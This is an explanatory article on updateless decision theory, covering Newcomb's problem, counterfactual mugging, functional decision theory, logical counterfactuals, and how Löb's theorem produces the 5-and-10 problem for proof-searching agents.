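# Updateless Decision Theory: Its Self-Referential Definition and Whether Uncertainty Removes Its Paradoxes

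## What is updateless decision theory, and what is it for?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should follow the plan that looked best by the beliefs it held before it observed anything. On most theories of choice, the agent revises its beliefs on the evidence and picks the act that looks best by the revised beliefs. An agent that follows UDT instead uses its original beliefs to choose the best rule for responding to evidence, then does what that rule prescribes for the evidence it has. The computer engineer Wei Dai set the theory out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, partly because the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had not yet published a related theory that people there were already debating.

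UDT is meant for situations where an agent would gladly bind itself in advance to an act it will not want to perform when the time comes. These situations are easiest to understand by looking at the two theories UDT competes with, both of which start from expected utility.

### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why the probabilities must depend on the act with a student who argues that studying is wasted effort because it is wasted if he will pass and wasted if he will fail. He ignores that studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose passing has a utility of 10, studying lowers utility by 2, and the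 chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.4 without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and not studying has 0.4 × 10 = 4.

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it makes an observation. After observing O, an agent ordinarily updates by replacing its probability for each state S with the conditional probability P(S | O), which is P(S and O) divided by P(O). This ratio is undefined when P(O) is zero.

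Philosophers disagree about how to read "its probability if the agent performs the act". Evidential decision theory uses the conditional probability P(S | A), so every good state that an act A is evidence for counts in favor of A. Causal decision theory uses the probability that S would hold if the agent were to do A, so only what A can bring about counts in its favor. The two theories agree in the student's case but recommend different acts in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

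An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box, and the transparent box holds $1,000. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both |
|---|---|---|
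| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. Under evidential decision theory, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under causal decision theory, the calculation treats the money as already in the box or already absent. If q is the agent's probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more for any value of q.

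One-boxers point out that they end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that a two-boxer makes the best of a worse situation. The dispute is still open. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one. Causal decision theorists do concede, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that an agent who expects to meet the predictor has good reason to develop a disposition to take one box, even if taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose.

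### Counterfactual mugging

Evidential decision theory avoids that split in Newcomb's problem, but has a split of its own in a case from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Dai restates the case with the sides of the coin swapped. Omega, a being that predicts choices reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives the agent $10,000 if so. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the $100.

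Dai wrote the case as a few lines of code, an example of a world program. A world program models the agent's situation, contains or calls the agent's decision function, and returns the resulting utility. The decision function is the mathematical function from observations to actions that the agent's own program computes. The agent starts with $100. If its decision function returns "pay" on heads, the agent ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If the function returns "refuse", the agent ends with $100 either way. Under the prior, paying is therefore worth $4,950 more.

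Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If the probability that Omega predicts payment is higher by d for an agent that pays than for one that refuses, paying gains half of d × $10,000 on average and loses half of $100, so paying is better whenever d exceeds one percentage point.

An agent that updates on seeing heads gives tails a probability of zero, so it considers only the $100 loss. Causal and evidential agents therefore both refuse to pay, though they would have agreed if asked early enough. The LessWrong wiki's article *Updateless Decision Theory* treats this conflict, which economists call dynamic inconsistency, as the reason for having UDT. According to the article, an evidential agent agrees to pay at any time before it learns how the coin fell, but a causal agent agrees only before Omega examines it to make the prediction, because a later promise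 can't cause the prediction. The article adds that an agent that thinks it might be the simulated copy in Omega's forecast may pay on ordinary causal or evidential grounds.

The same structure arises in realistic cases without Omega. Alice threatens to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Once Bob has stolen, carrying out the threat takes effort and gains Alice nothing, so a causal agent in her position doesn't do it, and if Bob understands this, he steals. An updateless Alice carries out the threat, provided that few people steal from someone known to carry out such threats.

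*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives a neater example, a card game. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's losses are set so that he does best by stating p honestly. If Alice draws Low, she wants to show the card, since p then falls to 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows a Low card, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so she loses $1 whenever she draws High, an average of 50 cents a game. If she never shows her card, Bob can only answer ½, and she loses 25 cents every time. Never showing the card is the better plan, even though it requires her to hide a Low card when showing it would save her 25 cents. For this to work, Bob only needs a correct idea of how Alice plays.

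A serious objection to paying Omega, as *Two Types of Updatelessness* puts it, is that the gain goes to other possible selves, in whom the agent no longer believes by the time it must decide, and that the size of the gain depends entirely on the prior. One commenter under Nesov's post illustrated this dependence by inventing No-mega, who pays $10,000 to any agent that would have refused Omega. An agent whose prior gives No-mega probability p and Omega the rest should adopt a policy of paying Omega only if (1 − p) × $4,950 exceeds p × $10,000, which requires p to be below about 33%. So UDT doesn't justify paying every stranger who claims to be making Omega's offer.

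A symmetric variant makes the case for paying look stronger. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, and pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it fallen the other way. Agents that pay now gain $9,900 on either result, and agents that refuse gain nothing. An agent that ignores the branch it is not in still refuses, which is good evidence that ignoring the other branch can be a mistake. The variant does not quite settle Nesov's original case, where an agent that pays after seeing heads loses $100 and the version of it that would have benefited never exists. Whether that agent chose well depends on whether one judges the choice from the prior or from the updated belief. UDT judges it from the prior, so, as *Embedded Agency* notes, the theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise.

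### One action at a time, or a whole policy

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) separates two ideas in UDT. The first is to choose using the prior. The second is to evaluate an option by supposing that the agent's algorithm outputs it, and to count the consequences everywhere that algorithm runs, including inside a predictor. The first idea alone does not yield one-boxing, since an agent could use its prior and still count only the causal effects of its acts. The second makes the definition appear circular, because the agent makes suppositions about the same function it is computing.

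Dai gave two versions of the theory. They are easy to compare with the evidential rule if E stands for the expected value under the agent's prior and U for utility:

- Evidential decision theory: on observing o, take the action a with the highest E(U | the agent takes a, and o is the case).
- UDT 1.0: on observing o, take the action a with the highest E(U | the decision function returns a on o).
- UDT 1.1: find the policy π with the highest E(U | the decision function is π), and on observing o do what π assigns to o.

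A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. UDT 1.0 drops the observation from the evidential formula but still chooses the action for one observation at a time. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, show how this can go wrong. An experimenter offers an agent a choice between a red button and a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and offers the buttons again. Choosing green both times pays $10, choosing red both times pays $5, and choosing different colors pays nothing. The agent knows these terms throughout.

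Let p be the agent's probability that its other self presses green, and suppose that its own press does not change p. Pressing green is worth 10p dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p), so red is worth more when p is less than one third. An agent whose prior puts p below one third presses red in both rounds and collects $5. Its belief that its other self would probably press red turns out to be correct, so the result gives it no reason to reconsider.

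A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies. Green in both rounds pays $10, red in both pays $5, and the two mixed policies pay nothing. It picks green in both, whatever it believes its other self will choose. UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can differ here only because the agent can tell the rounds apart. If the experimenter did not say which round it was, the agent would observe the same thing in both, and UDT 1.0 would also choose green.

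UDT 1.0 can also fail without a gloomy prior. In the example that led Dai to revise the theory in 2010, Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and pays each $10 if they choose differently between A and B. If copy 1 thinks that its choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses A, then by symmetry its choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options look worthless. If it instead thinks that its choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options look equally good and it may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons identically and also chooses A, so neither is paid. No belief about how the two choices are related lets UDT 1.0 win the money reliably. UDT 1.1 does so by choosing the whole policy "A if numbered 1, B if numbered 2" at once.

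The drawback is the size of the search. With two actions and thirty possible observations, there are 2³⁰ policies, about a billion. Demski and colleagues consider it infeasible to build a powerful agent that chooses its whole policy in one computation, so they find UDT 1.0 more promising to study despite its coordination failures.

### Proof, truth and "if"

Both versions need some way to work out what follows from a supposition about the decision function. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the answer. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), wrote it as a function M(X, Y, E), which gives the probability that the world programs would run through the sequence of histories E if the agent returned output Y on input X. The agent then picks the Y that maximizes the sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all E. In UDT 1.1, a whole input-output mapping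 replaces X and Y. This definition states precisely what M must compute, but not how to compute it. One natural way is to have the agent prove what follows from each option, which takes some logic.

A formal system consists of an exact language, axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, which describes the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms specify how adding one, addition and multiplication behave. They also include induction, the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every natural number. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A computer can check whether a given list is a proof.

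A statement such as "this program returns green on this input" can be translated into the language of arithmetic, because numbers can encode programs and the successive states of a running program. If a program halts, Peano Arithmetic proves what it returns, since one can turn the record of the run into a proof. An agent that knows its own source code and the world program can therefore search for proofs about its payoffs and its own action.

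A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency matters because in ordinary logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. A system is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger property. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Peano Arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" creates no contradiction. The enlarged system is consistent but unsound, because the new axiom is false. (Löb's theorem, a later related result, concerns what a system can prove about the truth of its own theorems.) Almost all mathematicians believe that Peano Arithmetic itself is sound, and if it is, an agent that reasons in it will never prove a falsehood about what it does.

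That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because formal systems read "if" as the material conditional. Under that reading, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. For an agent whose program in fact presses green, "if the agent presses red, it receives a million dollars" and "if the agent presses red, it loses a million dollars" are therefore both true. Peano Arithmetic proves both because it proves that the agent presses green, so neither sentence shows what would happen if the agent pressed red.

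In everyday speech, the useful conditional is the subjunctive one, about what would happen if the agent were to press red. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that such a sentence is true if its second half holds in the nearest possible world where its first half holds. This works reasonably well for coins and boxes. But a fixed program run on a fixed input returns the same output in every possible world, just as 7 is always odd. There is no possible world in which the green-pressing program returns red, so Stalnaker's rule counts every conditional that begins "if the program were to return red" as true.

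## Why does the theory refer to the agent's own decision function?

An agent could avoid impossible suppositions by asking only about its physical act, such as what would happen if its hand pressed the red button, and not about its program's output. Causal agents do roughly this, and they usually get only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai instead has the agent ask what would happen if its program returned a given output.

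Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The agent has its own source code S and a string of bits X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must output a string Y. It considers what would follow if S, run on X, returned Y rather than some other string Z. Running S would not help, because the agent is trying to work out what S should be.

Any program that calls S on X receives Y, and an agent that knows the program can trace the difference through the rest of its run. Dai calls these computational consequences. The choice of Y also has logical consequences for programs that never call S. If a program instead calls S′, a different piece of code that always returns what S returns, the choice fixes what that program receives too. Logical consequences can also arise when S′ matches S only partly, such as when it returns only the first bit of S's output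 or agrees with S on only some inputs. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S, so preferences about the world become preferences about how this program runs. Dai considers how to translate them faithfully a major open problem.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs to show what an agent gains by referring to its own decision function. Each program must cooperate or defect without contact with the other. Both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, a causal agent values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. It therefore defects, as does its copy, and each gets 1. An agent that considers what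 follows from each output of their shared function compares 2 for "cooperate" with 1 for "defect", and cooperates.

Cooperating can still be the better choice when the opponent is an imperfect copy of the agent. If the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better as long as the opponent matches the agent more than 75% of the time.

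Newcomb's predictor resembles such an opponent, since it forecasts by working through a model of the agent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number.

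The input X also achieves much of what updating achieves in other theories. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls, and the agent must give a probability that each ball drawn will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the color that comes up. If the first ball was red, the agent considers what follows if its function returns p on the history "red". That output matters only in runs that begin with a red ball, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is also red. The agent therefore maximizes 4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 4/9, the Bayesian answer. The agent can ignore the other runs without setting their probability to zero, because nothing in them depends on this output. In counterfactual mugging, the tails run does depend on the output for heads, so an updateless agent and a Bayesian one choose differently.

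### Controlling a program that has no inputs

Someone who wants to control a system normally looks for a variable to set, such as the dial on a thermostat. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, points out that the world programs of UDT have no such variable. Newcomb's problem looks like this:

```
world():
    opaque = 0      if agent() is "both", otherwise 1,000,000
    extra  = 1,000  if agent() is "both", otherwise 0
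    return opaque + extra
```

Neither `world` nor `agent` takes an input. Replacing each call to `agent` with the agent's code would give a single program with a fixed output and nothing left to adjust.

Nesov explains how an agent can still control such a program in terms of what the agent knows. The output of `world` is already determined, but the agent has usually not worked it out. The agent usually can't infer whether statements about its own decision are true, but it can make them true by deciding. Suppose it has shown that `world` returns 1,000,000 if `agent` returns "one box", and 1,000 if `agent` returns "both". By settling its own output, it then settles the output of `world`. Only the conditional about the action it doesn't take will be empty, because its first half is false. (An agent can go wrong by relying on empty conditionals, which are the source of spurious counterfactuals.)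 Nesov calls this ambient control, in which the agent acts through every place where its decision affects what can be inferred, rather than from one location.

The claim that anyone controls a mathematical function may seem a stretch. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a causal agent in a deterministic world faces the same difficulty, since it can really take only one act and also compares imagined worlds in which that act differs. This is a fair reply to an objection from determinism, but the two cases are not quite alike, because the causal agent could have acted differently given a different past, while the same function cannot give a different output on the same input.

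Nesov also warns against writing the dependence into the problem. Suppose `world` receives the action as an input, while the predictor runs other code, `agent2`, which looks nothing like `agent` but returns the same output. The problem is the same, but a solver will be tempted to vary only the input and ignore the decision's effect on the prediction. Nesov advises giving the agent the two programs and letting it work out how one depends on the other.

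### The circular equation

In the notation of Demski and colleagues, UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, is the rule

π\*(o) = argmax over a of E(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here π\* is the policy the agent actually follows, u is utility, and "argmax" picks out the action with the highest value. The symbol π\* appears on both sides, so the rule seems to define the agent's action on o in terms of that same action. UDT 1.1 has the same feature, but it selects a whole policy instead of a single action.

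Demski and colleagues remark in a footnote that quines resolve the circularity. A quine is a program that prints its own source code without looking it up. English has a rough equivalent:

> Write the next sentence, then write it again in quotation marks. "Write the next sentence, then write it again in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces the whole text, because the text uses the same words twice, once as the instruction and once as the material it works on.

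The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938, his second recursion theorem. Let F be any program that takes the text of a program and an input. Then there is a program e that, on every input x, does what F does when it receives e's own text and x. The construction takes three steps:

- For any program text s, let d(s) be the text of a program that, on input x, runs s on the pair (s, x).
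- Write a program T that takes a pair (s, x), forms d(s), and runs F on d(s) and x.
- Let e be d(T). On input x, e runs T on (T, x). T forms d(T), which is e itself, and runs F on e and x.

For UDT, F takes a program text and an observation. It estimates the expected utility of each action on the supposition that this program returns that action on that observation, then returns the action with the highest estimate. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program applies F to its own text. Such a program needs a name for its own output but does not need to compute that output in advance, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares call the self-reference "harmless". Demski and colleagues read "π\*(o) = a" as a sentence in the agent's own language that means something like "I do a". This sentence is neither a contradiction nor a tautology to an agent that does not yet know its policy.

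The definition would become viciously circular again if F estimated the consequences by running the program it received, because e would then run itself, and that run would start another, without end. The agent therefore has to reason about its program without executing it, either by proof or by some kind of educated guess.

Kleene's theorem supplies a program for any computable method of estimation, even a bad one, so neither the theorem nor the equation determines what the estimate should be when the supposition is false. Suppose we assign a value of $0 to any action the agent does not take. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a policy of taking one box then satisfies the equation, because $1,000,000 is more than $0. But a policy of taking both boxes also satisfies it, because $1,000 is more than $0. The equation favors one policy only when something fixes the value of the action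 not taken.

Ordinary conditional probability does not solve the problem either. If the agent is certain what its function returns, every other output has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on those outputs are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if a deterministic algorithm returned something other than what it does return, and how the failure would spread to other algorithms. They are not sure these questions are meaningful.

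### Replacing the agent with another program

The simplest alternative is to define the theory without referring to the agent's own decision function. For each policy, the agent replaces itself with that policy in the world program and runs the result. It then chooses the policy that earns the most. Each run is an ordinary computation with a true answer, so the agent never has to suppose something impossible.

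Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, notes that this replacement gives correct evaluations in a "behavioral" universe, where any two agents that act alike receive the same utility. The universe in that model takes the agent as an explicit input, so it is clear where the replacement goes.

The method fails when the world contains an unlabeled copy of the agent. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs `agent2`, suppose one replaces `agent` with "take one box" and leaves `agent2` alone. The payoff is then whatever the opaque box holds. Replacing `agent` with "take both" instead adds $1,000. Taking both boxes therefore comes out ahead whatever `agent2` returns, which is the causal argument for two-boxing. A commenter under Nesov's post proposed this replacement, and someone replied with the `agent2` case. Benson-Tilsen keeps the self-reference because the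 aim is to understand agents that can recognize their own copies by deduction.

One could also replace `agent2`, but only after finding out that it computes the same function, and no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether an agent would recognize its own algorithm if it were written in a foreign programming language or obscured. The opponent that matches the agent 80% of the time is even harder to handle, because it contains no exact copy to replace.

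Yudkowsky and Soares examine a more abstract version, in which the agent asks what would happen if it made its decisions with some other function, goes through a list of candidates, and imitates the best. But the predictor forecasts the function the agent actually runs, which searches the list and is not itself on it. For the forecast to match the choice, the agent must imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function expects it to behave like the candidate. The agent is then again supposing that a fixed function returns something it does not return.

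### Setting the output by stipulation

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the supposition and stipulate its effects. Their theory, functional decision theory (FDT), takes its method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. Intervening on a variable means setting its value, ignoring the arrows into it, and recalculating only the variables downstream. An FDT agent intervenes on the variable for the output of its decision function, rather than the variable for its physical act, as a causal agent does.

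In the causal graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output of the agent's decision function to both the act and the forecast. Setting the output therefore changes both, and taking one box has the higher expected utility, with the same values as under evidential decision theory. When an FDT agent observes something, it intervenes on a different variable, the output of its function on that observation, instead of revising its probabilities in the usual way. In this respect it is updateless.

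*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, defends the theory. Its title refers to a case based on a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in 1978. Death tells a traveler in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. His appointment book contains a perfect forecast of where she will be. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost that Yudkowsky and Soares put at $1,000. A causal agent treats the book's entry as fixed, so the more she expects to stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. If she instead supposes a different output of her decision function, the entry changes with it. Fleeing would then cost her $1,000 without helping her escape Death, so she stays.

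These results depend on having the right graph. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable method for logical arrows, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They require the graph as an input because they know of no definition of conditional probability that works for false logical sentences. This is close to what Nesov warned against, since the dependence that the agent was supposed to discover is now given as part of the problem. The self-reference also remains, because the agent's model contains a variable for the output of FDT when run on that same model.

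Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and UDT researchers often call them logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory account of them is FDT's main drawback compared with causal decision theory, but they describe the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. FDT also doesn't need a general theory, only answers to questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function had a different output, and people handle these fairly well.

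The twin prime example supports less than it seems to. Nobody had settled the conjecture when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, so for all anyone knew, it could have been false. An agent that has worked out its own choice no longer has that uncertainty. Their other example, Fermat's last theorem, is more relevant. Mathematicians know that it is true but can still say that elliptic curves would have different properties if it were false, because the proof links the two subjects. A predictor that runs the agent's code provides an equally clear link, but many cases do not. A critical blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, asks whether changing my algorithm would change my brother's, or that of an almost exact copy of me. Its author doubts that there could be an answer.

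The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published parts of a critical report he had written on the paper as a journal referee. He knows of no good model for supposing something impossible, and he has three specific worries:

- Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods when they argue by contradiction, and they then accept whatever follows. If FDT's suppositions work like that, taking both boxes would lead to an empty box, to a full one, and to a box with a round square in it.
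- An agent that supposes a false output presumably stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic. But the axioms entail that the supposition is false, so the agent's degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability.
- The supposition concerns a function that covers every decision problem. If the agent supposes a different output for one problem, it is unclear whether it may hold the outputs for other problems fixed. If it may not, FDT could recommend an act here because of what a different act would gain somewhere else.

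Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A, which is possible. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. "My decision function" can mean the particular function I run, or whichever function I run, as "the mayor" can mean whoever holds the office. On the second reading, my decision function could have returned something else, because I might have run a different function. According to Kocurek, the theory still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and staying in Damascus on this reading. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if it is certain which function it runs and stays certain under the supposition.

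Few people know which function they run, so this reply makes the objection much weaker for human beings. It helps UDT less, because Dai's agent has its own source code from the start, and Kocurek agrees that artificial agents with such access may have to reason directly about impossible suppositions. An agent that uses the second reading also loses its reason to cooperate with a copy that came about independently. If I had run a different function, a predictor who studied me would have forecast differently, but a stranger who happened to run my original function would presumably still have run it.

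Some agents can't avoid reasoning about impossible suppositions, which raises the worry that their probabilities are incoherent. Kocurek answers it by distinguishing the theorist's use of words like "not" and "and" from the agent's. The agent's beliefs can obey the laws of probability as the theorist states them, even if the agent interprets its own logical symbols in a nonstandard way while it entertains the supposition. This answers the charge of incoherence but doesn't determine which probabilities the agent should have. Several accounts of counterpossibles exist, and Kocurek concludes that the problem is solvable but that the best solution remains an open question.

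### Advice or design

Schwarz also finds some of FDT's recommendations "insane". Suppose a blackmailer will reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. FDT says to refuse, because people who predictably refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of your options.

This disagreement rests on two ideas of what a decision problem is. An adviser talks to someone already in a situation and takes that situation as given. A designer picks a decision procedure, puts it into the problem and sees how well it does, and the procedure may run more than once, for instance inside a predictor. The difference is clearest in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the large box if it forecasts that the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one full.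 An adviser whose client sees two full boxes notes that taking both brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. A designer compares what procedures earn on average. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a procedure that leaves the small box earns about $990,000, and one that takes it earns about $11,000.

Schwarz accepts that an engineer would have reason to take this view, but denies that FDT always does best even then. In his strongest example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. An engineer who designed only the son would have him remain childless, since the engineer has no control over the father's past choice.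 An engineer who installed one procedure in every generation might well choose FDT's answer. So the designer's view does not by itself vindicate FDT. Whether it does also depends on how many instances of the decision function the designer controls.

Dai's post takes the designer's point of view when it asks what S should be. A commenter there suggested that an agent should do what its designer would have wanted, as if the designer had written a giant table with the best output for every input. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. The designer can consistently suppose that the agent gives any of the possible outputs, because the agent's code does not exist yet. Once the designer has finished the code, each output is fixed. If the designer has not filled in the table, the agent must work out the missing entry itself, which requires evaluating outputs that its code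 will never return.

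## How can a valid proof about one's own choice lead to a bad choice?

An agent can evaluate outputs that it will never return by proving what follows from each of them. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev described a simple agent of this kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), building on ideas of Dai and Nesov. His model has two deterministic programs. `agent()` returns an action, and `world()` calls `agent()` and returns a utility. The agent has the source code of both and does two things:

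1. It goes through all proofs up to some maximum length and notes every theorem of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
2. It finds the theorem with the highest u and returns the a in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, short proofs from the code of `world` alone show that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes one box without having to examine its own code. Its choice makes the first half of the better theorem true, as in Nesov's account of control, and it receives the million.

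A misleading theorem can't do much harm here. Suppose the agent could prove that taking one box yields 42 as well as 1,000,000. Both can't be true if it takes one box, so it could prove that it doesn't. In a few more steps, it could prove that taking one box yields a billion, because anything follows from a false supposition. It would then take one box to get the billion, contradicting its proof that it doesn't. A sound system can't prove anything false, so the agent finds only one payoff for each action, provided that the length limit on proofs leaves room for those few extra steps.

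Even after proving both payoffs, the agent cannot itself prove that it will take one box, because it would first have to rule out another proof that taking both yields more. That would amount to proving its own formal system consistent, which Gödel showed is impossible. Not knowing its own choice helps the agent, because it then has no proof that the other choice is impossible.

The weak point is the limit on proof length, which Slepnev calls a "magic constant" in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) because nothing in the world program determines its value. If the limit is too low for a complicated world, the agent misses the theorems it needs. Without a limit, the search never ends, so the agent has to stop once it has a theorem for each action, and it may stop at a misleading one. Löb's theorem explains how a sound system can prove misleading theorems that the agent will act on.

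### Löb's theorem

If Peano Arithmetic is sound, "if S is provable, then S" is true for every sentence S, but Peano Arithmetic proves this conditional only when it also proves S. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Martin Löb discovered this while answering a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability. If H is equivalent to "H is provable", Peano Arithmetic proves "if H is provable, then H", so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

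The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces the proof with a mock argument for Santa Claus. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then what it states holds, and since S is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, Santa Claus exists. But this is S itself, so S is true, and Santa Claus exists.

This is Curry's paradox. It doesn't arise in arithmetic, because no arithmetical formula expresses "is true". But one does express "is provable", and with that replacement the argument becomes a valid proof of Löb's theorem. Write □A for "A is provable in Peano Arithmetic" and → for "if ... then". The proof uses three facts:

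- If Peano Arithmetic proves A, it also proves □A.
- Peano Arithmetic proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- Peano Arithmetic proves that if □A, then □□A.

Suppose that Peano Arithmetic proves □A → A. A construction similar to a quine provides a sentence S that is provably equivalent to □S → A. Peano Arithmetic can then prove each of these lines:

| | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → (□S → A) | definition of S |
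| 2 | □S → □(□S → A) | line 1 and the first two facts |
| 3 | □S → □□S | third fact |
| 4 | □S → □A | lines 2 and 3, with the second fact |
| 5 | □A → A | the starting supposition |
| 6 | □S → A | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | S | line 6 is equivalent to S |
| 8 | □S | line 7 and the first fact |
| 9 | A | lines 6 and 8 |

Gödel's result about consistency is the special case in which A is a contradiction. Line 5 is then the statement that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and line 9 is the contradiction.

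For most sentences, "if S is provable, then S" is as hard to prove as S. Sentences about an agent that acts on proofs can be an exception. Suppose an agent searches all proofs and presses a button if it finds a proof that it will press the button. Then "if it is provable that the agent presses the button, the agent presses it" follows from the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent presses the button, so the agent presses it, even if the button is useless.

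### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent that compares payoffs can fail in the same way. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and the world program returns the amount it takes. Benson-Tilsen gives the agent an oracle, an idealized subroutine that correctly determines whether any statement is provable, so the agent needs no limit on proof length. For each bill, the agent uses the oracle to go through a list of possible payoffs and records the first one for which "if I take this bill, I get this payoff" is provable. It then takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff.

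Suppose that the list for the $5 bill starts with 5 and the list for the $10 bill starts with 0. Peano Arithmetic can then reason as follows:

1. The world's code shows that if the agent takes $5, it gets $5. This payoff comes first on the list, so the agent records 5 for the $5 bill.
2. Suppose it is provable that the agent takes $5.
3. Then it is provable that the agent does not take $10, since it takes only one bill.
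4. Then "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is provable, because its first half is provably false.
5. The agent asks about 0 before it asks about 10, so it records 0 for the $10 bill.
6. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes $5.

Peano Arithmetic therefore proves that if it is provable that the agent takes $5, then the agent takes $5. By Löb's theorem, it also proves that the agent takes $5, without the supposition in step 2. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, the agent takes the $5.

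Everything the agent proved is true. It gets $5 if it takes $5, and "if it takes $10, it gets $0" is true because it does not take $10. The second statement is a spurious counterfactual, a conditional that can be proved only because the agent does not take the action it describes. The result gives the agent no reason to reconsider, since it expected $5 and received $5. *Embedded Agency* adds that more thought or learning would not correct the error.

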